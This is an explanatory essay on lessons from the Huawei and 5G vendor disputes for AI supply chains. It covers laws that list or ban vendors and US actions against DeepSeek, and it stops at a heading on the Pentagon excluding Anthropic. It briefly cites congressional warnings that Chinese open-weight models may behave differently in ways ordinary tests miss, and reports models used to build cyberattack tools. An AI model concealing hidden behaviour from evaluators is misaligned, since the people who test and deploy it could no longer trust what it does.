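# Lessons from the telecom equipment security disputes for controlling AI supply chains

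## Huawei, 5G and the parts of an AI supply chain

Huawei, founded in Shenzhen by Ren Zhengfei in 1987, is the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment. From about 2010, governments in North America, Europe and the Pacific had to decide whether to let Huawei and a smaller Chinese maker, ZTE, supply the mobile networks that their citizens, companies and armed forces use. They worried that the Chinese state might make a supplier act against its customers. Officials call a supplier in that position a high-risk vendor.

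Britain began by inspecting Huawei's products. In November 2010 the company agreed to open them to British officials, and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which Huawei owned and the government oversaw, started work in Banbury. In October 2012 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives called Huawei and ZTE a national security threat. Australia shut both companies out of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile technology, in August 2018. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive exports. The United States was now restricting what Huawei could buy as well as what it could sell. In January 2020 Britain decided to allow Huawei a limited part in its 5G networks. It reversed that decision in July, after new American export rules put Huawei's supply of chips in doubt, and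 told operators to remove the equipment by the end of 2027.

American politicians now treat the telecom disputes as a precedent for artificial intelligence. Seven senators cited the programme that removed Huawei equipment from American networks when they urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese AI models, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, doubts that Washington is reading the precedent correctly. Whether the precedent applies to AI depends on what made telecom suppliers dangerous and how many of those properties an AI supplier's product shares.

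### What the operator buys and what the vendor keeps

A mobile network has two main parts, the radio access network (RAN) and the core network. The RAN consists of the masts and base stations that connect phones by radio and pass their traffic to the core over a cable or radio link. The core authenticates users and routes their traffic. Governments worried about the core first because it handles every user's traffic, while a single base station handles only a neighbourhood's.

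Companies such as Vodafone and BT operate networks but don't make the equipment, which comes from a few suppliers. Purdy, Yordanov and Kler (2020), in *Don’t Trust Anyone*, name Nokia, Ericsson, ZTE and Samsung as the main choices for 5G radio equipment besides Huawei. All three writers worked for Huawei, or had done, so their praise of its technology should be read with caution, but their opponents agreed that there were few suppliers and that no American company could supply a complete 5G network. They also point out that a supplier's nationality is a rough guide to where its equipment comes from. Ericsson made its 5G gear in Nanjing and had 11,000 staff in China, and a Chinese state enterprise held just over 49 percent of Nokia's main Chinese subsidiary.

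A base station is largely a computer, and its software changes throughout its life. The vendor writes the security patches and new features because it has the source code. Its engineers may also need to log in remotely to find a fault, and some operators pay the vendor to run parts of their networks. An operator that inspects the equipment on the day of purchase therefore inspects only one version of it, and a later update can change what the equipment does.

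Criminals have shown how useful that kind of access is. In 2013 thieves got into the American retailer Target through its air-conditioning contractor, which had remote credentials for monitoring store temperatures. The breach cost Target $292 million. In 2017 attackers put malicious code in CCleaner, a popular program for cleaning up computers, and used the corrupted version to get into at least 11 companies. Purdy and colleagues use both cases to argue that an operator should distrust every supplier equally, wherever it has its headquarters. But the cases also suggest that the location of the headquarters matters, because access this useful to a thief who steals it is at least as useful to a state that can order the contractor to hand it over.

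### Espionage, disruption and dependence

Critics of Huawei often ran together three different harms, which call for different remedies.

Espionage is the most familiar risk. Someone could use the equipment to copy calls, messages or records of who contacted whom. People usually imagine this happening through a backdoor, a hidden function that gives someone access or control the owner did not agree to. End-to-end encryption protects what people say, but, as a privacy advocate noted in SecurityWeek's *Huawei and Supply Chain Security*, a backdoor in the network could still collect the metadata, which reveals a good deal by itself.

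The second fear is that a supplier could use a kill switch to disable a product after selling it. The security technologist Schneier, in *Every Part of the Supply Chain Can Be Attacked*, thinks this is worse than eavesdropping because 5G is meant to connect cars, appliances and power plants, and whoever controls the network might turn off the power or make the cars crash. Thomas Donahue built his whole case on the "worst possible day", a military crisis in which American forces need networks that an enemy's vendor supplied. Purdy and colleagues at Huawei replied to his article that an enemy would find it easier to jam the radio signals or send a submarine to cut a cable. That is a fair point about traffic between continents, but it is less persuasive for a national network with thousands of sites on land, where one bad update could reach equipment that a saboteur would have to attack piece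 by piece.

A country can become dependent on a supplier even if the equipment has no hidden functions. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion of Chinese state credit to build a national telecom network, on terms that no Western lender would match. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But the government had awarded huge contracts without competition, with repayment stretching over a decade, and it lost so much leverage that it eventually split the follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. "The dependency was the power," Sharma concludes. Even a full inspection of ZTE's code would not have revealed this dependence, which came from the contracts.

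### A duty to assist the state

The legal case against Chinese vendors rests mostly on the National Intelligence Law, which China's legislature adopted in June 2017. Article 7 obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work, and to keep what they learn of it secret. Three weeks after the law was adopted, Tanner (2017) warned in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law* that the new duties were ill-defined and open-ended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre believed Beijing could use the law to order Huawei to spy, according to the American Foreign Policy Council's newsletter, *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 19*. The Czech cyber security agency gave the same reason for its public warning against Huawei and ZTE in December 2018.

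Huawei denies that it has any such duty. Its main evidence was a May 2018 opinion from Zhong Lun, a Beijing law firm, which found that Chinese law does not require vendors to plant backdoors and that Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad fall outside the intelligence law's territorial reach. Huawei later circulated a review of that opinion by the British firm Clifford Chance. *Lawfare by proxy*, an essay by Sinopsis, a research project on China that follows Huawei in Central Europe, pointed out that Huawei's publicity omitted Clifford Chance's disclaimer that its review should not be taken as a legal opinion on Chinese law. One of the two Zhong Lun lawyers was a member of the Communist Party.

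Lester Ross, a partner at WilmerHale in Beijing, told the Financial Times that the argument about backdoors was "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence work. Wang Congwei, a lawyer at another Beijing firm, said Huawei "cannot refuse". Zhong Lun answered that the law does not compel "malicious activities". *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025), a brief for Sweden's National China Centre, finds nothing in the law's text to stop it from covering a whole Chinese corporate group, in which case a parent company could instruct its foreign subsidiary to help.

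A narrower reading of Article 7 deserves more attention than it got. Jeremy Daum, who writes for the website China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that it is far from clear that the drafters meant to make anyone actively gather information. The law has penalties for obstructing intelligence work but none for declining to take part. Yet Daum also thought that a company would struggle to resist a direct request, whatever the law says. Carlsson and Sinopsis, on the other side of the dispute, reach the same conclusion because both think the law wrote down what was already normal practice. The House committee had made the argument in 2012, five years before the law existed. The wording of Article 7 therefore matters less than the time both sides spent on it would suggest. Huawei would find it very hard to refuse a request from Beijing, though none of this is evidence that Beijing has made one.

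Andy Purdy, Huawei's chief security officer in the United States, told SecurityWeek that neither the Chinese government nor the Party had any influence over the company's business. Tony Scott, a former chief information officer of the US government whose paper on the subject Huawei paid for, argued that a single unambiguous backdoor, once discovered, would destroy Huawei's business worldwide, so a rational company would never plant one. The example of Crypto AG, which Purdy and colleagues themselves bring up, makes this argument less reassuring. Crypto AG was a Swiss maker of encryption machines, secretly owned by the CIA and German intelligence, that sold compromised equipment to more than 120 governments for decades.

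### The public record of misuse

There is no publicly confirmed case of a state using a Huawei backdoor for espionage, as Sharma wrote in September 2026. By then, several governments had had strong reasons to find and publish such a case for more than a decade. The public record does contain a handful of incidents, but the evidence for them varies widely in quality.

The most serious case concerns the African Union. China paid for its $200 million headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012, and Huawei supplied most of the computing equipment. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported, from unnamed sources inside the organisation, that the building's servers had sent large amounts of data to Shanghai between midnight and two in the morning, every night for five years. Security staff had also found microphones in desks and walls. The Financial Times confirmed the breach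 with its own sources a few days later, while China called the story preposterous and the Union's new chairman denied knowing about it. New America's *What’s the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019) finds that nobody has publicly shown how the data left the building. A former researcher at the US National Security Agency (NSA) told Congress that the Chinese military could have planted its tools without the vendor's knowledge. Somebody probably spied on the African Union, but Huawei's involvement is a guess.

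In a second case, from Italy, Bloomberg reported in April 2019 that Vodafone security documents from 2009 and 2011 described hidden backdoors in Huawei's fixed-line equipment. Hill, in *Vodafone found backdoors in Huawei equipment*, reports that Vodafone confirmed the vulnerabilities but said it had resolved them with Huawei. A Vodafone spokesman told Business Insider that the supposed backdoor was telnet, a common remote-login protocol that the developers had failed to remove, and that the company had no evidence of unauthorised access.

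Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, said in 2013 that he had seen hard evidence of backdoors and of espionage by Huawei, though he was by then a director of Motorola Solutions, which had fought Huawei in court. In February 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported a claim by American officials that Huawei had been able since 2009 to secretly use the access that network equipment provides for police wiretaps. Even if true, this doesn't show that Huawei ever did so. A review that the White House ordered in 2012 found no concrete evidence for the House committee's suspicions of spying.

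British inspectors, who had better access to Huawei's code than anyone else outside the company, reported plenty of bad engineering but no backdoor. Thomas Hatch, a software executive who used to work in US intelligence, told SecurityWeek that spy agencies prefer what he called "technical negligence", meaning flaws that pass for innocent mistakes. New America describes a backdoor as a vulnerability plus the intent to put it there and the ability to exploit it, and code by itself seldom reveals intent. An inspection that finds no backdoor therefore cannot clear a vendor. But treating every bug as a possible backdoor would put every vendor under suspicion, since they all ship bugs.

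In November 2026 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei on ten of twelve counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets and bank fraud, but acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge (Telecompaper, *Huawei loses US criminal case over trade thefts and bank fraud*). *Huawei versus the US* (Saunders, 2026), a mid-trial opinion piece, asked after seven weeks of prosecution testimony where the espionage evidence was. The verdict gives governments a good reason to put less weight on Huawei's word, but it isn't evidence about whether anything is hidden in a base station.

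The best-documented cases of states tampering with communications equipment are Western, and Crypto AG is the clearest example. Schneier says the NSA also subverted Cisco routers bound for the Syrian telephone company by intercepting them during shipping. China's best-known intrusion into American telecoms, the Salt Typhoon hacking campaign, struck large carriers that did not run on Huawei equipment. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a House investigation which found that three Chinese state-owned telecom firms still had equipment and data-centre space in the United States, and that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. These findings concern companies that carry traffic rather than hardware makers.

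*Huawei*, a sceptical review from the University of Technology Sydney, calls the espionage claims against the company vague and poorly substantiated, but its summary also allows that a ban from 5G may be prudent. These positions are consistent because the governments that acted against Huawei were judging what it could do and whom it would have to obey over the twenty years or so that a network lasts. Such a judgement can be sound without a proven incident. It is also very easy to apply too widely, because almost any foreign supplier of products containing software could fail the same test.

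### Chips, model weights and cloud services

An AI system also reaches its users through a chain of suppliers, and the links that matter most here are chips, model weights and cloud services. AI chips are processors that do the enormous amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run a model. They sit in servers in data centres. The American company Nvidia is the leading seller, and Huawei makes its own. Model weights are the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. Cloud services rent out computing power or the use of a finished model over the internet. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and usually sells access to the model as a cloud service.

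| | Base station | AI chip | Open model weights | Cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it after delivery? | The operator, though the vendor's engineers often keep remote access | The owner of the data centre | Anyone who holds a copy | The provider; the customer only gets access |
| Can the buyer copy it? | No | No; making one takes an advanced chip factory | Yes, perfectly and almost for free | No; at most the customer can copy out its own data |
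| Can the supplier change or stop it? | Yes, through updates, and by withholding support or parts | In part, through updates to the software that runs it, and by refusing support or further sales | Not a copy that someone has already downloaded; it can hold back the next version | Yes, at any moment, for one customer or for all |
| How hard is it to replace? | Very: crews must visit each site, and few vendors exist | Hard: new hardware, few makers, and software that engineers must adapt | Easy for the file, harder for the tools and custom versions that users build on it | Easy for simple uses, hard once a customer's data and software depend on one provider |

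Open weights are the part of an AI supply chain least like a base station. Sharma calls a downloaded weight file "genuinely unlike a Huawei switch", because the user can run it on private machines and keep it forever. The developer has no maintenance login and can't update the model unless the user chooses to install something new, which removes most of the worry about a kill switch. Inspectors would still need to check for hidden behaviour trained into the model before release. Users who want to keep up also still depend on the developer for the next release, and Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its laboratories' most advanced models. Licences can restrict use too. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the licence required large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement.

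A cloud provider receives its customers' data and can close their accounts, so it needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. These powers are an open part of the service, whereas telecom critics feared that Huawei might secretly have them over its customers.

Chips are the part of the AI supply chain most like telecom hardware. They are physical and expensive, few companies make them, and they run on the vendor's software. Much of the lock-in comes from that software. Engineers have spent years writing programs for Nvidia's, which is called CUDA. Sharma sees Chinese firms trying to build something similar around their open models. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a data format it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and when its latest model came out in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on the first day.

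Judging the links one at a time can therefore mislead. When Malaysia announced what it called sovereign AI in 2025, the system was a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips. The model's weights alone would have left Malaysia free to switch, but the chips would have tied it to a supplier. The government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. For now, the ties are loose. Sharma describes a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter as still "a shopper". Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and developers in Southeast Asia deliberately mix American and Chinese base models to avoid relying on either country.

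In the telecom disputes, the United States and its allies worried most about Chinese vendors. The biggest suppliers of chips and cloud services are American, so other countries now have to consider what Washington might make those suppliers do. African sovereign-AI projects, for example, rely heavily on American clouds and grants. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule capping how much AI computing power much of the developing world could buy, then rescinded it by May.

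## How governments list and ban telecom vendors

Private companies buy most telecom equipment, so a government needs a legal power to keep out a supplier it distrusts. Since 2018 the United States, Britain, India and China have each created or strengthened such a power, and the European Union is still debating its own. Most of these laws let officials name a company whose products others may not buy or install. The hard choices are whether to name a whole country instead, how much a government must prove before it acts, and whether the restrictions apply to everyone.

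### The American lists

Congress wrote the first American list in Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019, which became law in August 2018. The section named Huawei, ZTE and three Chinese makers of radios and cameras: Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Since August 2019 federal agencies may not buy systems in which those companies' products are a substantial or essential part. Since August 2020, under a much broader clause, agencies also may not sign contracts with a company that uses the listed products in its own systems, even in offices that do no government work. This rule about government purchasing therefore changed what many private firms could install. The Defense Secretary can add any supplier that he reasonably believes is owned by, controlled by or otherwise connected to the Chinese government.

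Congress had made the decision itself, so no agency had to prove anything against the five companies. Huawei sued in Texas in March 2019, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2020, reasoning that Congress may decide how to spend public money and that Huawei could still sell to everyone else.

Companies without federal contracts could still buy from Huawei. In May 2019, President Trump's Executive Order 13873 gave the Commerce Secretary power over them too. The Secretary can forbid almost any American transaction in information technology if a foreign adversary owns, controls or has legal authority over the supplier and the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage or catastrophic damage to infrastructure, or another unacceptable risk to national security. The department's rules, issued in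 January 2021, list the adversaries, including China. Officials first send the companies a preliminary finding, and the companies have 30 days to contest it or offer safeguards. After the final decision, they can only challenge it in court.

Commerce took five years to ban a company this way. In June 2024 it banned Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Kaspersky offered to let an independent party check its products, but Commerce refused because Russia would still have had legal power over the company. In January 2025 the department used the same order to write a rule for a whole class of products. The rule covers cars whose internet-connection hardware or driving software comes from companies tied to China or Russia.

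The list with the most force today is the Covered List, published by the telecom regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Under a law passed in early 2020, the FCC must add equipment once Congress, the Commerce Department or a national security body has found an unacceptable risk, but it does not choose the entries itself. At first, a listing only stopped operators from spending federal subsidies on the equipment. The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 then required the FCC to stop approving listed equipment. Since nobody may import or sell a radio device in the United States without the FCC's approval, a listing became a ban on new models.

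In October 2025, the commissioners went further, barring new devices that contain listed components and creating a procedure for restricting models they had already approved. In December 2025, after a finding by a group of security agencies, the FCC added drones and key drone parts made in any foreign country to the list, and in March 2026 it did the same with consumer routers. Models with existing approval could stay on sale, and makers can ask the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security for an exception. Unlike Huawei, which is listed because of who it is and whom it answers to, these products are listed because of where they were made. A new router made in Taiwan is covered even though no one has claimed that Taiwan would order its manufacturers to attack Americans.

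Courts have narrowed these powers only slightly. Hikvision and Dahua challenged the FCC's ban, and in April 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld their place on the list, ruling that Congress had endorsed it. But the court sent back the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure", which limited where the companies could sell cameras, because it was broad enough to cover almost anything.

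### Britain's two notices

Britain's ban on Huawei's 5G equipment had no legal force for more than two years after July 2020. Parliament created the power to enforce it in the Telecommunications (Security) Act of November 2021. *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) explains how the UK government used that power in October 2022. The government sent Huawei a designation notice, which classed the company as a high-risk vendor and gave the reasons. It also sent 35 operators a designated vendor direction, which told them to stop installing new Huawei 5G equipment immediately and remove existing equipment by the end of 2027, with earlier deadlines for the most sensitive parts. Only the direction imposes duties, and only on the operators, so Huawei broke no British law by being designated or by offering its equipment for sale.

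The minister makes both decisions. She must judge that the notice is necessary for national security and that the demands on operators are proportionate. She may weigh anything from the quality of the goods to a foreign state's influence over their maker. She must also consult the vendor and the operators where practicable. In the 2022 consultation, a few operators warned that two interim deadlines could cause outages, so ministers moved both but kept the final date and eight other interim ones. A vendor that still objects can ask a judge to review whether the minister acted lawfully, but the judge will not decide afresh whether the vendor is dangerous.

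Britain's reasons for restricting Huawei were unusual. American sanctions on Huawei's chips had changed its products, and the National Cyber Security Centre advised that it could no longer manage the risks, although neither Huawei nor Beijing had done anything new. The designation notice also listed other reasons.

### India's approved list and China's closed reviews

India restricts telecom vendors without naming them. In December 2020 the cabinet's security committee approved a directive, effective June 2021, that lets operators connect new equipment only if it is a "trusted product" from a "trusted source". The National Cyber Security Coordinator, an official in the prime minister's security staff, decides which products qualify, on the advice of a committee chaired by the deputy national security adviser. Vendors must disclose where their components come from. Operators do not have to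 remove equipment they already have, and existing maintenance contracts continue.

Under India's approved list, a supplier may not sell until someone approves it, whereas the American system lets a supplier that nobody has examined sell until someone lists it. India therefore never had to announce a ban on Huawei or ZTE, which left Beijing no decision to protest against. India's private operators built their 5G networks with equipment from Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. But a vendor that never receives approval has little to appeal against. Officials must also examine every product, including those from suppliers nobody worries about, which is manageable for base stations because few companies make them.

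China has the same kind of power and uses it with less explanation. Rules issued in 2020 and tightened in 2022 require operators of critical infrastructure to submit purchases that might affect national security to the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Reviewers consider, among other things, whether politics or diplomacy could interrupt the supply, much the same worry that Western governments have about Huawei. In March 2023 the regulator opened a review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. Seven weeks later it announced that Micron's products posed "relatively serious" security problems, which it never published, and told infrastructure operators to stop buying them. Many observers took the decision as retaliation for American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, imposed five months before the review began.

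Nokia and Ericsson face contract reviews in China, though the country has not declared a ban on either company. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Chinese state-backed buyers were sending the two companies' contracts to the same regulator, which could take three months or more to review them and did not explain how it judged them. Even if a contract passes, the delay may lose the business to a Chinese competitor. The two companies' combined share of China's mobile network market fell from 12 percent in 2020 to 4 percent in 2024.

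### Europe's voluntary toolbox

The European Union began with non-binding advice because its treaties leave national security to each member state. The 5G toolbox that the member states and the Commission agreed in January 2020 recommended that governments assess each supplier's risk, including possible interference by a foreign state, and keep high-risk suppliers out of the sensitive parts of their networks.

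Governments followed this advice unevenly. Sweden banned Huawei and ZTE from its 5G networks in October 2020. By June 2023, according to the Commission's count, only ten of the 27 member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude a high-risk supplier. In 2025 Spain's interior ministry was still paying for Huawei systems to store police wiretaps. At a meeting of telecom ministers in June 2026, Sweden blamed this fragmentation on the toolbox being voluntary, as Agence Europe reported in *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*.

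A voluntary scheme also leaves each government to face Chinese pressure alone. In December 2019 the Chinese ambassador in Berlin warned of consequences if Germany excluded Huawei, and brought up German car sales in China. After Sweden's ban, Ericsson's share of China Mobile's large 5G orders dropped from about 11 percent to about 2 percent. Under a binding European rule, 27 countries would at least have shared the blame.

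The European Commission proposed such a rule on 20 January 2026, in *The Cybersecurity Act 2*. It had considered two milder options, issuing more voluntary toolboxes or making the existing 5G toolbox compulsory, but chose a general system covering 18 sectors, from energy to transport. The European Parliament's summary, *Cybersecurity Act 2*, describes the effect on mobile networks as "mandatory derisking".

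National cyber security authorities, at the request of the Commission or of at least three member states, assess the risks in a supply chain within six months. If the Commission believes a significant threat requires faster action, it can consult the member states and make the assessment itself. The Commission then identifies the "key assets" in that chain, meaning the parts that perform sensitive functions or depend on very few suppliers. It can require safeguards for these assets, such as a second supplier or an end to remote access, or ban high-risk suppliers from them. A committee of national officials can block these decisions by a qualified majority. In telecoms the Commission wanted to skip most of these steps, so the draft already lists the key assets of mobile, fixed and satellite networks and bans high-risk suppliers from them. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove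 those suppliers' equipment.

As in Britain, the duties fall on the buyers. An operator that kept banned equipment in a key asset could be fined up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover.

Governments that wanted European action still disliked handing the decision to the Commission. In May, the Council of the European Union recorded in its *Progress report* (2026) that several delegations had formal reservations about how the Commission would identify high-risk suppliers. Some asked the Council's lawyers whether the proposal had the right legal basis, since the Commission had presented a security measure as a rule for the internal market. At the June meeting, Spain insisted that member states "must play a role in defining" the risks, while Finland welcomed the freedom to adopt stricter rules at home. But Access Partnership, a consultancy, pointed out in *Protecting the ICT Supply Chain* (2026)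 that letting countries add their own rules could bring back the fragmentation the law is supposed to end.

### What a government has to prove

To use any of these powers, governments need to show only that a supplier is exposed to pressure from a foreign state, not that it has attacked a customer. The Commission's draft is the most explicit about this. Officials could list a supplier after establishing only where it is based and who controls it. If the supplier didn't answer their questions in time, they could assume the answers that would justify listing it.

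Access Partnership objects that this test concerns the country and takes little account of the company. It suggests requiring evidence of a concrete risk, such as a supplier having sent sensitive data abroad or scouted targets for a foreign state's hackers. It warns that without such evidence, Europe can expect long disputes and accusations of protectionism.

Banning vendors without proof of deliberate wrongdoing can cause disputes, but requiring that proof would make the law ineffective. Inspectors can rarely tell whether a flaw was planted or accidental, so the law would probably never apply to a competent spy, and it would apply to a saboteur only after the damage was done. The argument for acting on exposure alone is that nobody can rebuild a national network quickly enough when a crisis is imminent.

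But almost any foreign supplier could fail an exposure test, so suppliers need safeguards elsewhere in the law. The Commission's draft confines bans to key assets, requires officials to consider the cost and the available alternatives, and lets a supplier respond before it is listed. A listed company that changes owners can ask for a new assessment. It can also apply for an exemption, which the Commission must decide on within nine months, but to get one it must prove the absence of "any possible exercise of undue interference" by its home state. Huawei could hardly meet that standard while China's intelligence law is in force, even if its code were secure. The exemption might suit a European-run company with a Chinese shareholder.

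China's treatment of Micron shows how an exposure test works without procedural safeguards. The company lost customers because of an unpublished finding that it could not answer. American and British decisions have been more open, but courts in both countries mostly check whether officials followed the procedure and defer to their judgment of the danger. A vendor has the best chance of changing the outcome before the decision, when it can still offer safeguards or a different timetable.

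### Naming countries or naming companies

Under the Commission's draft, officials would designate a country as a cybersecurity concern before listing any of its companies. They would consider whether its laws make firms report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them, whether courts or democratic bodies could correct abuses, and whether hackers operate from its territory without its government helping to stop them. The draft names no country, but people in Brussels and Beijing had little doubt that it was aimed at China, which since 2021 has required companies to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours.

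In April 2026 MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, called the EU's concept of "non-technical risk" subjective and arbitrary and threatened countermeasures if the EU adopted the plan. It argued that the proposal broke World Trade Organization rules and, as several member states were also arguing, intruded on their control of their own security. China repeated the trade complaint at a WTO meeting in June, as the state-run Global Times reported in *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). China had itself banned Micron on secret security grounds, which weakened its complaint that such tests were arbitrary but made its threat of countermeasures credible.

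The Dutch government also had doubts. Its justice minister told parliament on 19 June that a power to label entire countries could have far-reaching economic and geopolitical consequences, and that the criteria were too vague. A later economic study, funded by the Netherlands China Business Council, put the first-year loss to Dutch businesses at between €290 million and €2.2 billion, according to *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026), by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. The wide range suggests that little is known about which suppliers the law would cover.

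In late November 2026 Politico reported that the member states had dropped the power to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*). They kept the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment, so Huawei could still face restrictions (Le Monde Informatique, 2026, *Cybersecurity Act*). General security assessments of each sector will cover risks from foreign states without singling out any country. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the change. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called it a mistake and argued that Europe loses geopolitical influence if it will not name its high-risk adversaries.

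As of early December, the change is the governments' negotiating position and not yet law. The Parliament has an equal say over the final text and could try to restore the power to designate countries. Much of the original draft depended on that power. The draft defined a supplier as high-risk if it came from a designated country or had an owner there, and the 36-month removal deadline for mobile networks started when the list of such suppliers was published. Without designated countries, no supplier meets that definition. The original draft also allowed a ban on a single company, but only in "exceptional circumstances" and only if the company posed a significant risk to at least three member states. Negotiators will have to broaden that provision or write a new test if they want to remove Huawei on the same schedule.

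Groothuis is right that listing companies instead of countries has a drawback, but how much it matters depends on the market. One finding about a country covers every supplier there, including those that don't exist yet. With a list of companies, officials must keep adding subsidiaries, renamed brands and new entrants, and make a fresh case for each. The drawback hardly matters in mobile networks, because China has two major vendors and every security agency in Europe already knows them well. It matters more for cameras or solar equipment, which many Chinese companies make. Open-weight AI models would be harder still to police company by company, since a laboratory that no regulator has heard of can publish one overnight.

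Naming a country instead of a company makes a ban too broad. It treats a maker of harmless parts like a maker of core network software, and it publicly insults the other government, which invites a response. The American rule on foreign-made routers is so broad that it covers factories in allied countries as well as those in China. Even a ban on Huawei alone rests on a judgement about China, so the dispute in Brussels was partly about who would take the blame for that judgement. Britain made it in a notice addressed to one company, and India made it without publishing any names.

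## The same legal powers used on AI suppliers

Congress wrote most of these American powers with telecom and computer equipment in mind, but little in them is specific to hardware. Since early 2025, American officials have used them, or close copies of them, against Chinese developers whose AI models are cheap and popular, and against Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company that refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose.

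### DeepSeek on government devices

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in the United States. The app sent whatever users typed to servers in China, where the data fell under the intelligence law that had worried telecom regulators. Governments began by removing the app from their own devices. Texas, Taiwan and Australia did so within about two weeks, and New York and Virginia soon followed.

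Those orders suit an app that the developer runs itself. They make less sense for DeepSeek's open weights, because a copy on an agency's own server sends nothing to China. When the Czech cyber security agency warned against DeepSeek's products in July 2025, it left out open models that users run locally with no connection to the company.

Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act named DeepSeek specifically, as Congress had named Huawei in 2018. It gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove from its systems and devices any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the investment fund behind it. Contractors may not use that AI in Pentagon work either, though the Secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and testing.

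Thirty days is much shorter than the seven years Britain gave its mobile operators. An administrator can block an app or delete a file in minutes, but may not know the file is there. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, rename it and build it into another product, so a contractor might be running a model based on DeepSeek's without knowing it.

### Why the limits stop at government purchasing

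A government needs very little justification for choosing what it buys, and the judge who dismissed Huawei's lawsuit in 2020 relied on that freedom. The US government would need a different power to stop a private company or a student from using a Chinese AI model, and the telecom powers that cover private buyers are hard to apply to AI. The FCC's bans work because new radio devices need its approval, but AI models don't need any agency's approval before someone posts them online.

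The closest fit is Executive Order 13873, the basis of the Kaspersky ban. But the order rests on a 1977 emergency powers statute, and Congress has since barred presidents from using that statute to regulate imports of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on this exception in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. It is unclear whether model weights would fall under it. They resemble Kaspersky's program because they are numbers that a computer uses to do work. But they also resemble informational materials, because they are openly published, often alongside a research paper, and many exist to produce text.

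Congress could pass a new law without that exception, but courts could still strike it down under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. The government's best precedent is from January 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the American service or see it banned. The justices accepted Congress's concern that the owner could collect data on 170 million American users. That reasoning would probably cover DeepSeek's app, but it gives much less support to a ban on downloading weights, because a downloaded model can run without sending data to its developer. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing Chinese AI technology, but Congress has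 not enacted it.

### The House committees' report

Some legislators, including the seven senators who cited the Huawei removal programme, want to go beyond purchasing rules. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report that starts from the same comparison with Huawei. "The United States has seen this movie before," the two chairmen wrote, recalling that small rural carriers kept buying Huawei's equipment after the House warning of 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

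During their seven-month investigation, the committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, though much of that use is hard to track. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. The committees also concluded that much of the models' apparent progress came from copying American models, using outputs that Chinese developers had harvested through fraudulent accounts.

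The committees believe Beijing is giving models away to make other countries dependent on them, and has now begun to exploit that dependence. They point to new licences with terms like Kimi K3's for large commercial users. They also warn that the models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss.

The chairmen's recommendations for the United States fall under five headings: build an American alternative, find out which models are running, share information about threats, penalise the illicit copying of American models, and set durable rules with allies. None of these headings calls for a ban, although "durable rules" leaves room for one. Building an American alternative is a sensible first step if companies choose Chinese models for their price. An inventory of the models in use would also help, since the chairmen concede that a renamed model is far harder to trace than a radio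 on a mast.

The comparison with Huawei works less well for some of the other dangers in the report. An American developer found in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. The chairmen also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks, where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Banning Chinese models inside the banks would not have kept the attacker out, because removing a supplier protects its customers from that supplier but doesn't stop others from downloading the same model.

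### How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

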